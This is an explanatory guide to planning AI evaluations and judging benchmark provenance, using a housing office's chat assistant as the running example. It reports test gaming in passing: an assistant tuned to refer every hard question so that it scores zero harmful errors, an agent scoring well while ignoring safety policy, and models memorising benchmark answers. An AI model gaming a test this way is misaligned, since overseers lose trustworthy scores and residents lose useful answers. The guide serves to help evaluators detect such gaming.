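In "define and construct", the organisation works out its measurements and builds the assessment. In NIST's terms, it tests the system through Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks, and the Blocks relate to the concepts it wants to measure. UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework*, a university notice, describes Blocks as targeted measurement domains. The housing office might have one Block for accuracy, one for harmful errors and one for whether residents understand the answers. Its Events could be a scripted run of 1,000 questions and an afternoon with a dozen residents at the counter, and its Tools could be an answer key, the chat logs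 and a short questionnaire. Drawing this up as a grid makes gaps obvious before the office spends any money, for example if no Event produces data on whether residents understand the answers.

The organisation then runs the assessment and collects the data ("apply and measure"), and finally interprets the results to support its decision ("synthesise and interrogate"). Suppose the assistant does well on the scripted run, but half the residents at the counter take "you may be entitled" as a promise. Whoever interprets the results has to work out that the answer key rewarded a phrase that misleads people, which an average of the two results would hide.

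The framework helps organise an evaluation but doesn't supply pass marks. NIST also asked commenters which kinds of TEVV work the framework fails to cover adequately. An office that has never evaluated an AI system will probably get more immediate help from the task lists in PREP-Eval, which Carro and colleagues wrote mainly for small and medium-sized teams without established procedures.

### What to test first, and how

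Say the office can spare 80 hours of caseworkers' time. It should rank the risks by how likely they are, how harmful they are and how soon anyone would notice. If the assistant gives the wrong opening hours, the resident finds a locked door and complains that afternoon. If it gives the wrong deadline for an appeal, the resident finds out after losing the right to appeal, and may never connect that loss to the assistant's answer. Caseworkers should spend the first hours testing for errors like the wrong deadline, because ordinary use won't reveal them.

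The office can also postpone any test that couldn't change its decision, such as a survey about the assistant's tone if the office would launch regardless of the results.

The method depends on the question. To find out how often the assistant is right, the office needs a fixed set of questions and a scoring rule. To find out whether a determined landlord could extract a tenant's details, it needs people to try. A script can check the five-second limit under heavy load overnight, at almost no cost, but to learn whether residents understand the answers, the office has to ask some of them. Automated benchmarks are cheap, and NIST says in its separate draft guidance on them (AI 800-2) that they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but cannot meet every evaluation objective.

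### Who sets the pass mark and who can refuse release

The person who will be accountable for the system's errors should set the pass mark. In the housing office, that is the head of benefits, advised by caseworkers who have seen how wrong answers affect households. It shouldn't be the vendor or the project manager, who has promised the mayor a launch in March.

The plan should also name someone who can refuse release. If the only person who can stop the launch is the person responsible for launching, they can ignore the threshold. Anyone who overrules a refusal should give written reasons, much as a federal agency's chief AI officer must when waiving a testing requirement. *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, matches each step of adopting AI to the teams most likely to carry it out. A small office can list its own steps, and who will carry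 out each one, on half a page.

Builders make poor final testers, even when they are honest. They have already fixed the failures they saw, so by launch the assistant can probably answer the questions they would think to ask. NIST's risk framework accepts internal experts as assessors if they weren't front-line developers, and even a small office can manage that. For example, the caseworker who helped the vendor write the assistant's standing instructions shouldn't mark its answers.

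The test questions need protecting too. Carro and colleagues suggest specifying up front which tests the team will use to check progress during development and which it will keep for the finished system. The office could give the vendor 100 practice questions in January and store the 1,000 final questions where the vendor can't access them. The office will still have a stake in the result because it spent a year choosing this vendor, which is one argument for paying an outside assessor when a mistake could be serious.

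### Why the pass mark comes before the results

Suppose the assistant gets 440 of 500 questions right, or 88%, and nobody has set a threshold. After a year of work, 88% looks quite good. Then someone notices that twelve of the wrong answers concerned student tenants, who "aren't really the target group", and leaving out those questions raises the score to 90%. Nobody has lied, but the office has adjusted both the pass mark and the result after seeing the score, so that the assistant passes.

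Repeating a test causes a similar problem, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. An assistant whose true accuracy is 93% has about a 7% chance of scoring 95% or better on a 400-question test. If the vendor runs five such tests with fresh questions and reports only the best result, the chance rises to roughly 30%. Carro and colleagues list other ways a developer can make its own system look better, such as choosing the most favourable metric or comparing the system only with rivals it beats.

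PREP-Eval addresses this with pre-registration, a practice borrowed from medicine and psychology. It has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. After the project plan, and before collecting any data, the team deposits everything it has written so far in a time-stamped repository, which can be private. The team can change the plan as often as it likes, but after the conclusions it files a final report that explains every departure, so readers can see when the plan changed.

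A date stamp alone can't stop a team from running the test, looking at the results and registering the plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues argue that outsiders should therefore be able to comment on the plan. If a review board demands even minor changes, a team that has secretly finished its test will only have data collected under the old plan. The housing office could send its plan to the city's auditor for comment.

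A team that pre-registers its plan can still explore freely if it labels the findings as exploratory, so critics are wrong to say that pre-registration prevents exploration. Their objection that it takes too much work up front is stronger. Carro and colleagues reply that planning early keeps teams from finding out too late, for example, that they have too little data for the analysis. But they concede that their protocol may take more resources than the alternatives, and they don't recommend it for very short timelines, purely exploratory work or routine tests with settled criteria.

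The evidence that pre-registration helps also comes mostly from other fields, where it tends to reduce false positives. Carro and colleagues apply PREP-Eval to six cases, but five are existing studies that they fitted to the protocol afterwards and the sixth is hypothetical. These cases show that people can fill in the protocol, but not that using it changes what AI evaluators report.

One of the six is close to the housing example. In 2024 a team at Tsinghua University tested CHOPS, a customer-service agent, on questions from a physics education platform. The team measured the agent's accuracy on instructions, its accuracy on questions about the platform's guide files, and the amount of text it used per question. Carro and colleagues wrote a criterion for the study, under which it would succeed if the measures reliably showed whether CHOPS beat other designs. That suits a research paper,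 but the criterion sets no score below which the platform should reject the agent. A housing office that copied it would learn which of three vendors' assistants was best but could still buy a bad one.

The case is also useful for planning a schedule. Carro and colleagues estimate 22 weeks for the whole project, including seven for preparing the data and only one for analysing the main results.

### The housing office's plan

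The office's one-page plan sets separate thresholds for overall accuracy and for harmful errors, because a good average can hide a dangerous weakness. *Beyond Task Completion* (2025) reports an example from tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. In one scenario, an agent scored 100% for using its tools in the right sequence but only 33% for following policy, because it acted without consulting the safety guidelines. A language model that judged the whole run gave it 72%, so the agent would have passed if the only threshold had been an overall score of 70%.

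| | Overall accuracy | Harmful errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant is right at least 90% of the time, like the phone line | At most 1% of answers to high-stakes questions are harmful |
| Questions | 500 picked at random from last year's enquiries | 500 from real cases about evictions, deadlines, income limits and lodgers |
| Scoring | Two caseworkers mark each answer against a key based on current rules; a third settles disagreements | The same people mark an answer as harmful if a resident who followed it could lose benefit or a home |
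| If the assistant refers the resident to a caseworker | Wrong, unless the contract requires it | Not harmful, but allowed for at most 100 of the 500 |
| Pass | 462 or more correct | 0 or 1 harmful |
| Near miss | 450 to 461 correct | 2 to 5 harmful |
| Fail | 449 or fewer correct | 6 or more harmful |
| System under test | The finished version, through the public chat window, with its search index and filters switched on | The same |
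| Who decides | Head of benefits; only the city's chief executive can overrule, in writing | The same |

The pass marks are stricter than the claims to make it unlikely that an assistant passes by luck. An assistant that was right exactly 90% of the time would reach 450 about half the time, but would reach 462 only about one time in 25. An assistant with a true harmful-error rate of 1% would also have about a one in 25 chance of producing no more than one harmful answer. A near miss is a score that appears to meet the claim but is too close to the claimed rate to rule out luck.

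If each of the two caseworkers spends two minutes per answer, the marking will take about 67 hours, which leaves 13 hours for disagreements and the afternoon with residents.

The 1% limit needs its own justification. Carro and colleagues leave release decisions out of their protocol because the right error rate depends on the use. An error rate of 1% may be fine for a program that sorts images but catastrophic for a self-driving car. If the office receives 3,000 high-stakes questions a year, a 1% limit allows harmful answers to up to 30 households. The head of benefits should see the limit expressed as a number of households before signing. If 30 is too many, the office should either set a lower limit and run a longer test, or keep these questions with caseworkers.

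The office also decides in advance what to do if overall accuracy falls just short of the pass mark. It tells the vendor what kinds of errors occurred but doesn't reveal the questions. The vendor gets one chance to fix the errors, and the office then repeats the test with 500 new questions and the same pass mark. The office reports both scores, because a second attempt makes it more likely that the system passes by luck.

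If the near miss is on harmful errors, the office can launch the assistant for everyday questions only and have it pass all high-stakes ones to caseworkers, so those residents would get the same service as today. But first the office must test whether the assistant recognises a high-stakes question, including one from somebody who only mentions "the letter". If the assistant fails in either column, the office does not launch it, however well it scores in the other.

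### Testing the model when the requirement concerns the system

A plan can name the wrong system to test. The vendor offers to save time by sending the 1,000 questions straight to the underlying model. That would give an accurate score for the model, but residents will never use the model on its own. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, attribute the habit of testing only the model partly to a split between professions. AI researchers concentrate on the model, software engineers on the quality of the whole system, and governance specialists on the effects on people.

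The signs are fairly easy to spot in a test report. The report gives a model version but no date for the search index and no mention of the filter, or its accuracy figure is the one that the model's developer published. If the office is still unsure, it can ask the vendor to rerun the rent questions with last year's rent limits in the index. If the score doesn't change, the test did not use the index.

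### Taking a finished process as proof

The other failure is harder to see because the paperwork looks good. Marks, who has spent much of his career on technology risk assessments, writes that an organisation can become very good at showing that it completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk. The housing office's file would be fully ticked and signed, but nobody could name a decision that the results had changed.

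Scores can mislead in the same way. According to Marks, NIST's draft warns of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good measure once people make it a target. A system tuned to a benchmark may do no better in real use. In the housing plan, the vendor could most easily avoid harmful errors by making the assistant answer every difficult question with "please contact the office". The assistant would then meet the target of zero harmful errors but be useless, so the plan caps referrals at 100. The vendor may find a way around the cap as well, so the office should keep reading transcripts after the scores look fine. If the score improves while complaints stay level, someone is probably tuning the assistant to the test without making it more useful to tenants.

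For any set of results, Marks would ask what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose these measurements, which assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what it didn't test. The last question is probably the most useful to a buyer, because vendors rarely volunteer the answer.

### The case for consistency

Tailored plans create a problem for everyone outside the organisation. If forty cities buy the same assistant and each writes its own plan, a state auditor has to deal with forty definitions of a harmful error. Marks worries that standardisation will strip TEVV of its value, but he accepts as reasonable that organisations want consistency, auditors want evidence and regulators want proof of suitable controls.

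*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), whose first author is also Carro, argues that a common structure would let public bodies scrutinise and compare evaluations more consistently. PREP-Eval follows the same idea. Organisations can keep their own methods, but all record their goals, measures, thresholds and departures from the plan under the same headings. The forty cities could go further by agreeing on one definition of a harmful error and sharing a core set of questions about national or state rules. Each city would then add questions about its own rent limits and residents.

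A city could still fill in every heading and choose a lax threshold. But the auditor could compare the forty thresholds, and a city that allowed harmful answers to 5% of its high-stakes questions when its neighbours allowed 1% would have to explain why.

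## Choosing a benchmark and tracing its origin

Marking 1,000 answers by hand would use up most of the housing office's 80 hours, so the vendor suggests relying on published scores. AI developers report results on dozens of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The vendor's slides show the model behind its assistant near the top of three benchmarks, none of which has a question about housing benefit. The office could still use such scores to narrow five candidate models to two, provided it knows where they came from.

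A benchmark's provenance is the record of who made and funded it, where its items and answers came from, how it has changed, and who has had access to it. Several of the most quoted benchmarks have had serious provenance problems, some of which became known more than a year after developers started advertising scores on them.

### What to ask before relying on a score

*Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), advises evaluators to survey the public benchmarks and record what each is said to measure and how that relates to their own objective. It also advises them to read some of the test items where they can. The housing office could read twenty questions in half an hour and see that a graduate-level chemistry benchmark has little in common with the enquiries the office receives. Evaluators should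 also check for saturation, which means that the best models score too close together for the benchmark to separate them.

The questions below concern only a benchmark's origin and use, not its construct validity (whether it measures the right ability).

| Question | What the answer changes |
|---|---|
| Who wrote it, and who paid? | If a developer on the list funded the test, look for the terms of the deal and for scores that somebody else produced |
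| Where did the items come from? | Models have probably trained on anything from the public web. If the makers kept only items that certain models failed, those models will look worse than they are |
| How did anyone check the answers? | A few minutes of review per item catches typos but misses many wrong answers |
| What error rate did audits find? | Errors limit how high an honest score can go, and small gaps between models near that limit mean little |
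| Which version is it? | Scores from different versions usually can't go in the same ranking |
| Who has seen the questions, and who has the answers? | A developer with access can tune its model to the test, even without training on the items |
| How likely is contamination? | A high score may show memory instead of ability |
| Who ran the test, and with what set-up? | Tools, computing budget and omitted items can move a score by more than the gap between rivals |

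### FrontierMath and its sponsor

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. At the time, leading models solved less than 2% of them. A month later OpenAI demonstrated a new model, o3, that scored a little over 25%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has the questions and solutions for all but a set of 50, for which it gets only the questions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was the sponsor, but many didn't know.

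An Epoch AI contractor publicly complained about this. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* quotes Epoch AI's reply that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a developer can benefit from access to the problems without training on them, for example by testing its experimental models on them and choosing the best performer to publicise.

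The set-up was another reason to be careful with the 25%. OpenAI ran the test itself, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several ways its procedure may have differed from Epoch AI's. OpenAI may have given the model better tools or more computing time, and it used an earlier set of 180 problems where Epoch AI later used 290. When Epoch AI tested the public release of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The released model also differed from the one in the demonstration, so the lower score doesn't prove cheating, but anyone who bought access to o3 because of the 25% got a different model from the one that achieved it.

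The answers turned out to be a bigger problem than the funding. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Any score from before that date, whoever ran the test, comes from the uncorrected version.

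The hardest part of the benchmark, Tier 4, is now too easy for the best models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version in September 2026 and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). That score, equivalent to 40 of the 41 private problems, suggests that the corrected answers are mostly right, because a model would rarely match a wrong answer by accident. A similar score from a developer that has never had access to the solutions would be stronger evidence.

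### SWE-bench Verified and its faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 public code projects. A model gets a description of a real bug and the code from before the fix, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI put the set together in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, with three reviewers per task, and rejected the bad ones.

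In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault was tests that required details missing from the task description. In one task, the hidden tests loaded a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix failed if it used another name.

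The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with, so it is a poor estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500, and some tasks outside the audit may also be faulty. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions an earlier estimate of 5–10%. If all 82 were impossible to pass honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would have left developers about three points to compete for.

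OpenAI had an interest in the matter because the 80.9% score belonged to a rival's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. But it published examples that anyone can check, and its own GPT-5.2 was among the models that had evidently been trained on the answers. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

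Old SWE-bench Verified scores are also hard to compare with one another. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because some tasks wouldn't run on their machines. Epoch AI uses 484, and calculates that leaving out the other 16 could shift a score by at most 3.2 points, and probably by far less. The set-up around the model affects scores more. When Epoch AI improved its tools, test environments and budgets in February 2026, scores rose significantly although the models hadn't changed. Results are therefore more useful when one outside group runs many models than when they are collected from developers' announcements. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed such a run by the benchmark's own makers for this reason.

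### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) presented a test of expert knowledge on behalf of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI developers. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions for a share of $500,000 in prizes. A question could go forward only if leading models failed it. The later paper in Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 of which produced questions that the models failed.

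That filter raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. When the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes. Suppose 4% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answers. Nearly all of those 2,800 would pass, making up more than a fifth of the 13,000 that passed. Catching them would then depend on the human reviewers, who had graduate degrees. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full.

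The 29% in that headline comes from FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature. It found that published research contradicted the official answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions, give or take four points. The exam's makers then checked a similar group of questions and found that experts disagreed on 18%, or 25% on a stricter count. Neither check covered mathematics, which makes up 41% of the exam. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a separate effort to repair the exam, sorts the faults into those in the question, the answer and the worked solution. Some are not due to anyone's mistake, such as a problem that later theoretical results made invalid.

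In early 2025 the best models scored about 8%, and errors in the answer key hardly affected the ranking. Those errors matter now that scores are much higher. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 74.2% with tools. If the 18% error rate held across the whole exam, a model that knew everything would score about 82%.

People who cite "HLE" may mean any of several tests. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* records that the makers finalised the set at 2,500 questions in April 2025, after removing errors that the public had reported and questions that a web search could answer. UK Government BEIS's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page in a widely used library of tests, still lists 3,000. The Center for AI Safety also keeps correcting another version, HLE-Rolling, which it last updated in September 2026.

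HLE-Diamond is probably the most useful version for comparing current models. Its makers refined it with input from researchers, and it has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives it a tenth of the weight in its main index and warns that Diamond scores aren't comparable with scores on the full exam. For the full exam, the firm used only the 2,158 questions without images, whereas 272 of the Diamond questions have images.

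### Picking the best of many entries

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena, rates models by visitors' votes. Visitors type a question, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer, so there are no official answers that could be wrong. In April 2025 Meta advertised second place for its Llama 4 Maverick, but it had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when the site added it.

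*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before launching Llama 4. Developers could try many versions and publish only the best result, which rewards luck just as repeating a test does. If luck typically moves each rating by 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will come out about 20 points too high. The paper also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received less than a third. In one experiment, training on such data more than doubled a model's win rate on a related test.

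The site's operators replied that every developer could submit as many variants as it liked and that their policy on testing unreleased models had been public for a year. They saw nothing wrong with a company finding out which version people prefer and then releasing it. They also objected that the doubled win rate came from a fixed set of questions marked by an AI model, not from the site's own votes. A Google DeepMind researcher disputed the count for his company, saying it had tested only one version of its Gemma 3 model in advance.

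The operators have a fair answer to the charge of favouritism, because they offered everyone the same deal. Their answer on selection is weaker. A reader who sees one rating can't tell whether it was the only attempt or the best of 27, and small developers can't afford 27 attempts. The site's funding has also changed since the dispute. It began as an academic project, but became a company in 2025 and now sells evaluation services to developers. A buyer should at least check that the leaderboard entry is for the exact version on sale.

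### Detecting contamination

The most direct way to look for contamination is to search a model's training data for the test items. Usually only the developer can do this, and the search misses items that have been reworded. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained a small model on paraphrased test questions. The model matched GPT-4, then the leading model, on those benchmarks, and standard overlap checks did not detect the contamination.

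Benchmark makers can put a "canary", a unique string of characters, in their files so that developers can filter the files out of training data. If a model reproduces the string, its training data included one of the files. But people who copy questions into a forum or a blog post rarely copy the string too.

An outsider can also try to get the model to recite the test. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of every SWE-bench Verified task and up to 15 turns to draw them out of three other models, including one from Anthropic and one from Google. Each model reproduced parts of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

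When a model recites the fix for a benchmark task, that is strong evidence that it was exposed to the task in training. Failure to recite the fix is only weak evidence against exposure, because a model can learn from a task without being able to quote it. Recitation also doesn't show how much the exposure raised the score. OpenAI has a rough indication for GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had considered almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description left out. It seems to have remembered the parameter from the software's release notes, which removing the benchmark from the training data would not have prevented.

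The last approach is to write a new test that resembles the old one and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) did this for a popular set of school mathematics problems. Scores fell by up to eight points for some families of models, but hardly at all for the leading models. The method works without access to training data, but it requires writing a second benchmark. A drop may also just mean that the new questions are harder.

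### Private, fresh and sequestered items

Since detection is unreliable, many benchmark makers try to prevent exposure by keeping the items private, but then outsiders can't find the mistakes. Anyone could download Humanity's Last Exam, and FutureHouse reported errors in it about six months after the launch. Nearly all of FrontierMath's problems were kept private, and it took a year and a half for anyone to announce that a large share were faulty.

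It is also hard to keep test questions private, because a test of a commercial model normally sends them to its developer's servers. To avoid this, Epoch AI ran one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, through another company's servers, which was possible because DeepSeek lets anyone host the model. The office's 1,000 questions will pass through the vendor's system on the day of the test, so the office should no longer treat them as private afterwards.

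Makers can compromise by publishing a sample of their prompts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) released about 20% of the 544 prompts in a Google DeepMind test of simple tasks. That sample of around 109 prompts is large enough for an outsider to make a reasonably good estimate of the error rate. FrontierMath's twelve public problems show what the questions look like but are too few for such an estimate. Being able to check the Google test matters because Google's own models compete in its rankings.

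Fresh test items avoid leaked answers for a while. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 mathematics problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, so there were no answers to leak. Lean, a program that checks proofs, marks the answers, and outsiders can inspect everything. The set was fully fresh for about two months, until OpenAI released more than 700 proofs in October that solved many of the problems at once. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that later models may train on published solutions.

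A housing office can get new test questions more easily than a mathematician can, because residents send in questions every week. But scores on March's and June's questions aren't directly comparable, so to compare two versions of the assistant, the office needs to run both on the same set.

Sequestered data is test data that an evaluator holds and never shows to developers. In July 2026, NIST started the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests models on such data. Organisations can take part in two ways (NIST, 2026). Data providers supply a task and an original dataset that nobody else can access, and learn how top models perform on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data. NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with their uncertainty.

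The design deals with several of the problems above, because a neutral party runs every model with the same metrics and developers don't get the test items. NIST treats the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. But the public has to trust NIST and the data provider on the quality of the answers. An error like those in FrontierMath could go unnoticed in a sequestered dataset for years, so it would help if NIST had a second group of experts check a sample of each dataset.

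AITE is also very small so far. The programme's road map (NIST, 2026) describes a launch with three tests and results from a single model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks but gives no dates. The first three tests use images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns that people shouldn't expect similar results on new data and tasks. The housing office could offer its old enquiries as a dataset, but NIST is choosing early data providers partly by how easily it can add their tests. Even if NIST accepted, the office would learn about the models, not the vendor's assistant.

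### DualChem

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from October 2026, is a good case for trying out the provenance questions because a vendor and a government centre made it together. It measures how much AI models help with chemistry that has both legitimate and harmful uses. Scale AI built it under a research agreement with CAISSI, NIST's centre for testing advanced models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the topic, experts assembled the 600 questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale then tested about 30 models, which were generally right about half the time; the best reached roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

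The government's part in choosing the topic is reassuring, since a vendor choosing alone might pick a subject where its customers do well. Scale still has a possible conflict of interest because it works for AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of the company in June 2025. Any ranking that includes Meta's models should come with a note about that stake. Scale also produced the published scores. CAISSI could settle most doubts by rerunning the benchmark on a few of the models.

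Scale says it withholds the data so that models can't have seen it, and secrecy also keeps the answers from people who would misuse them. The main missing information is the error rate in the official answers. Reviewers with graduate degrees also approved the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, another Scale project, and experts later disputed 18% of the official answers in the sample they checked. If DualChem had a similar error rate, a model scoring 67% would be much closer to the highest achievable score than it appears, and a government that took the score as a sign of limited ability would underestimate the risk. CAISSI should ask Scale how often independent experts disagreed with the answers, and publish the figure without the questions.

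### BetterBench and BenchmarkCards

An office with no time to investigate a benchmark can start from published assessments. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices, from the design of a test to its retirement, and found large differences in quality. Most benchmark makers didn't report whether differences between models were statistically significant, and most supplied no simple script for reproducing their results. MMLU, for years the most quoted test of general knowledge, scored much lower than GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, although model developers often list the two side by side. The project's website has the assessments and a checklist for benchmark makers.

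BenchmarkCards, by Sokol and colleagues (2024), is a template for describing a benchmark on a page or two, with headings for its purpose, data sources, method, risks and limitations. In a user study, people found that the cards made it easier to choose between benchmarks. A card describes a benchmark without grading it. (Evaluation Cards do a similar job for the results of a test.)

Benchmark cards and checklists both depend on what the makers disclose. A card for FrontierMath written in November 2024 would have left out OpenAI's involvement, and Epoch AI would have earned credit on a checklist for having experts vet the problems. An evaluator should therefore date the record and search again for audits and corrections before each use.

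### A provenance record for FrontierMath

The record below follows the questions from the start of the section. A first attempt at a similar record for another well-known benchmark takes perhaps two hours, mostly spent reading the maker's changelog and searching for audits.

| Field | FrontierMath, as of 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Version | v2, released 12 June 2026; 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4 |
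| Maker | Epoch AI, with problems by expert mathematicians |
| Funding | OpenAI; the investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot |
| Source of items | Original problems, written for the benchmark |
| Checking of answers | Expert vetting at first; an AI-assisted review followed by a human one in 2026 |
| Known errors | v1: 147 of 350 problems, of which Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12. v2: no published audit by outsiders |
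| Access | Twelve problems are public. OpenAI owns the problems it commissioned and has the solutions to most of them; Epoch AI set aside 50 solutions in the original set |
| Contamination risk | Low for most developers. Uncertain for OpenAI, which agreed only verbally not to train on the problems |
| Standard set-up | The model can run Python code and has a budget of one million tokens (word fragments), ten times the limit before November 2025 |
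| Who produces scores | Epoch AI, on the private problems; developers also publish their own. xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4 in 2025, and Epoch AI kept editorial control |
| Comparable with | Other v2 scores that Epoch AI produced. Not v1 scores, and not OpenAI's 25% for o3 |
| Status | Tier 4 saturated since September 2026 |
| Use for the housing office | None. It doesn't test reading rules or understanding residents, and Tier 4 can't separate the best models |

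## Judging whether a test supports the claim made from it

A benchmark can have an honest sponsor, a correct answer key and no leaked questions, and still be poor evidence for a particular claim. GSM8K, for example, is a widely used set of grade-school maths word problems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, consider it generally valid for measuring how well models do maths at that level. But its makers also presented it as a test of reasoning, and they attributed its difficulty to a mix of reading comprehension and logic. A model that gets a problem wrong may have misread it or reasoned badly, and the score doesn't separate the two. A vendor who cites the same score as evidence that a model can reason about tenancy rules is claiming much more than the test can support.

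Validity is therefore a property of the inference someone draws from a score. A test can support one claim but not another, so nobody can certify it as valid for all purposes. If a vendor calls its test "validated", the housing office should ask which claim, system and users the validation covered.

### Four kinds of validity

Psychologists developed most of this vocabulary for traits such as personality, which, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. Published lists of the kinds of validity overlap, and many writers treat construct validity as the overall question and the other kinds as evidence for it.

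| Kind | What it means | Evidence that establishes it | What its absence looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content validity | The items cover every important part of what the test should measure | People who know the work list its parts, and the items match the list | Whole topics have no items, or the items come from whatever data was handy |
| Construct validity | The score reflects the intended ability and little else | Scores track other tests of the same ability more closely than tests of different abilities; wrong answers trace back to a lack of that ability | Models lose marks over formatting or gain them from memorised answers |
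| Criterion validity | Scores agree with an independent standard that people already trust | Systems that score higher also do better on that standard, now or later | The system with the better score does worse work |
| External validity | The result holds outside the test conditions | Similar results with other users, wordings and settings | Accuracy falls once ordinary people use the system |

A test can be strong in one respect and weak in another. If the office draws 500 questions at random from last year's enquiries, the test covers the content about as well as any test could. But if the scoring rule only checks whether the assistant cites the right city rule, an answer that cites the rule and then explains it backwards gets full marks. The score then doesn't measure whether residents get correct advice.

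*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* distinguishes between a criterion, the quality that makes an answer good, such as correctness, and a metric, the formula that puts a number on that quality. People who treat the two as the same can't ask whether the metric suits the purpose. The criterion may also be too narrow. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, give the example of a public-service chatbot whose information is accurate but comes in a format that people with disabilities can't use. Even a carefully run accuracy test would miss this problem.

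Construct validity is usually the hardest to establish because most tasks need several abilities at once. Bean and colleagues found that 21% of the benchmarks they reviewed required answers in a machine-readable format such as JSON. Some models have difficulty producing this format, so a low score may reflect formatting errors. The evaluator can test formatting separately, or let the model retry when only the format is wrong.

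### What counts as an empirically validated method

NIST's generative AI profile, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Measure 2*, calls for "empirically validated methods" but doesn't define the phrase. It warns against anecdotal assessments, and says that testing a system on video games, or on tests designed for humans such as intelligence tests and licensing exams, doesn't guarantee that the system is valid or reliable in those fields.

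Exams that employers use to assess people are weaker evidence of what a language model can do. Say the city sets a written exam for new caseworkers and the assistant scores 96%. The exam can leave out most of the job because people who pass it can nearly always do the rest. Someone who has learned the lodger rules will also notice that a message contains two questions, or that the writer has confused two letters. Nobody has established that this holds for a language model, which may answer every exam question about the rules correctly and still miss the second question in a message.

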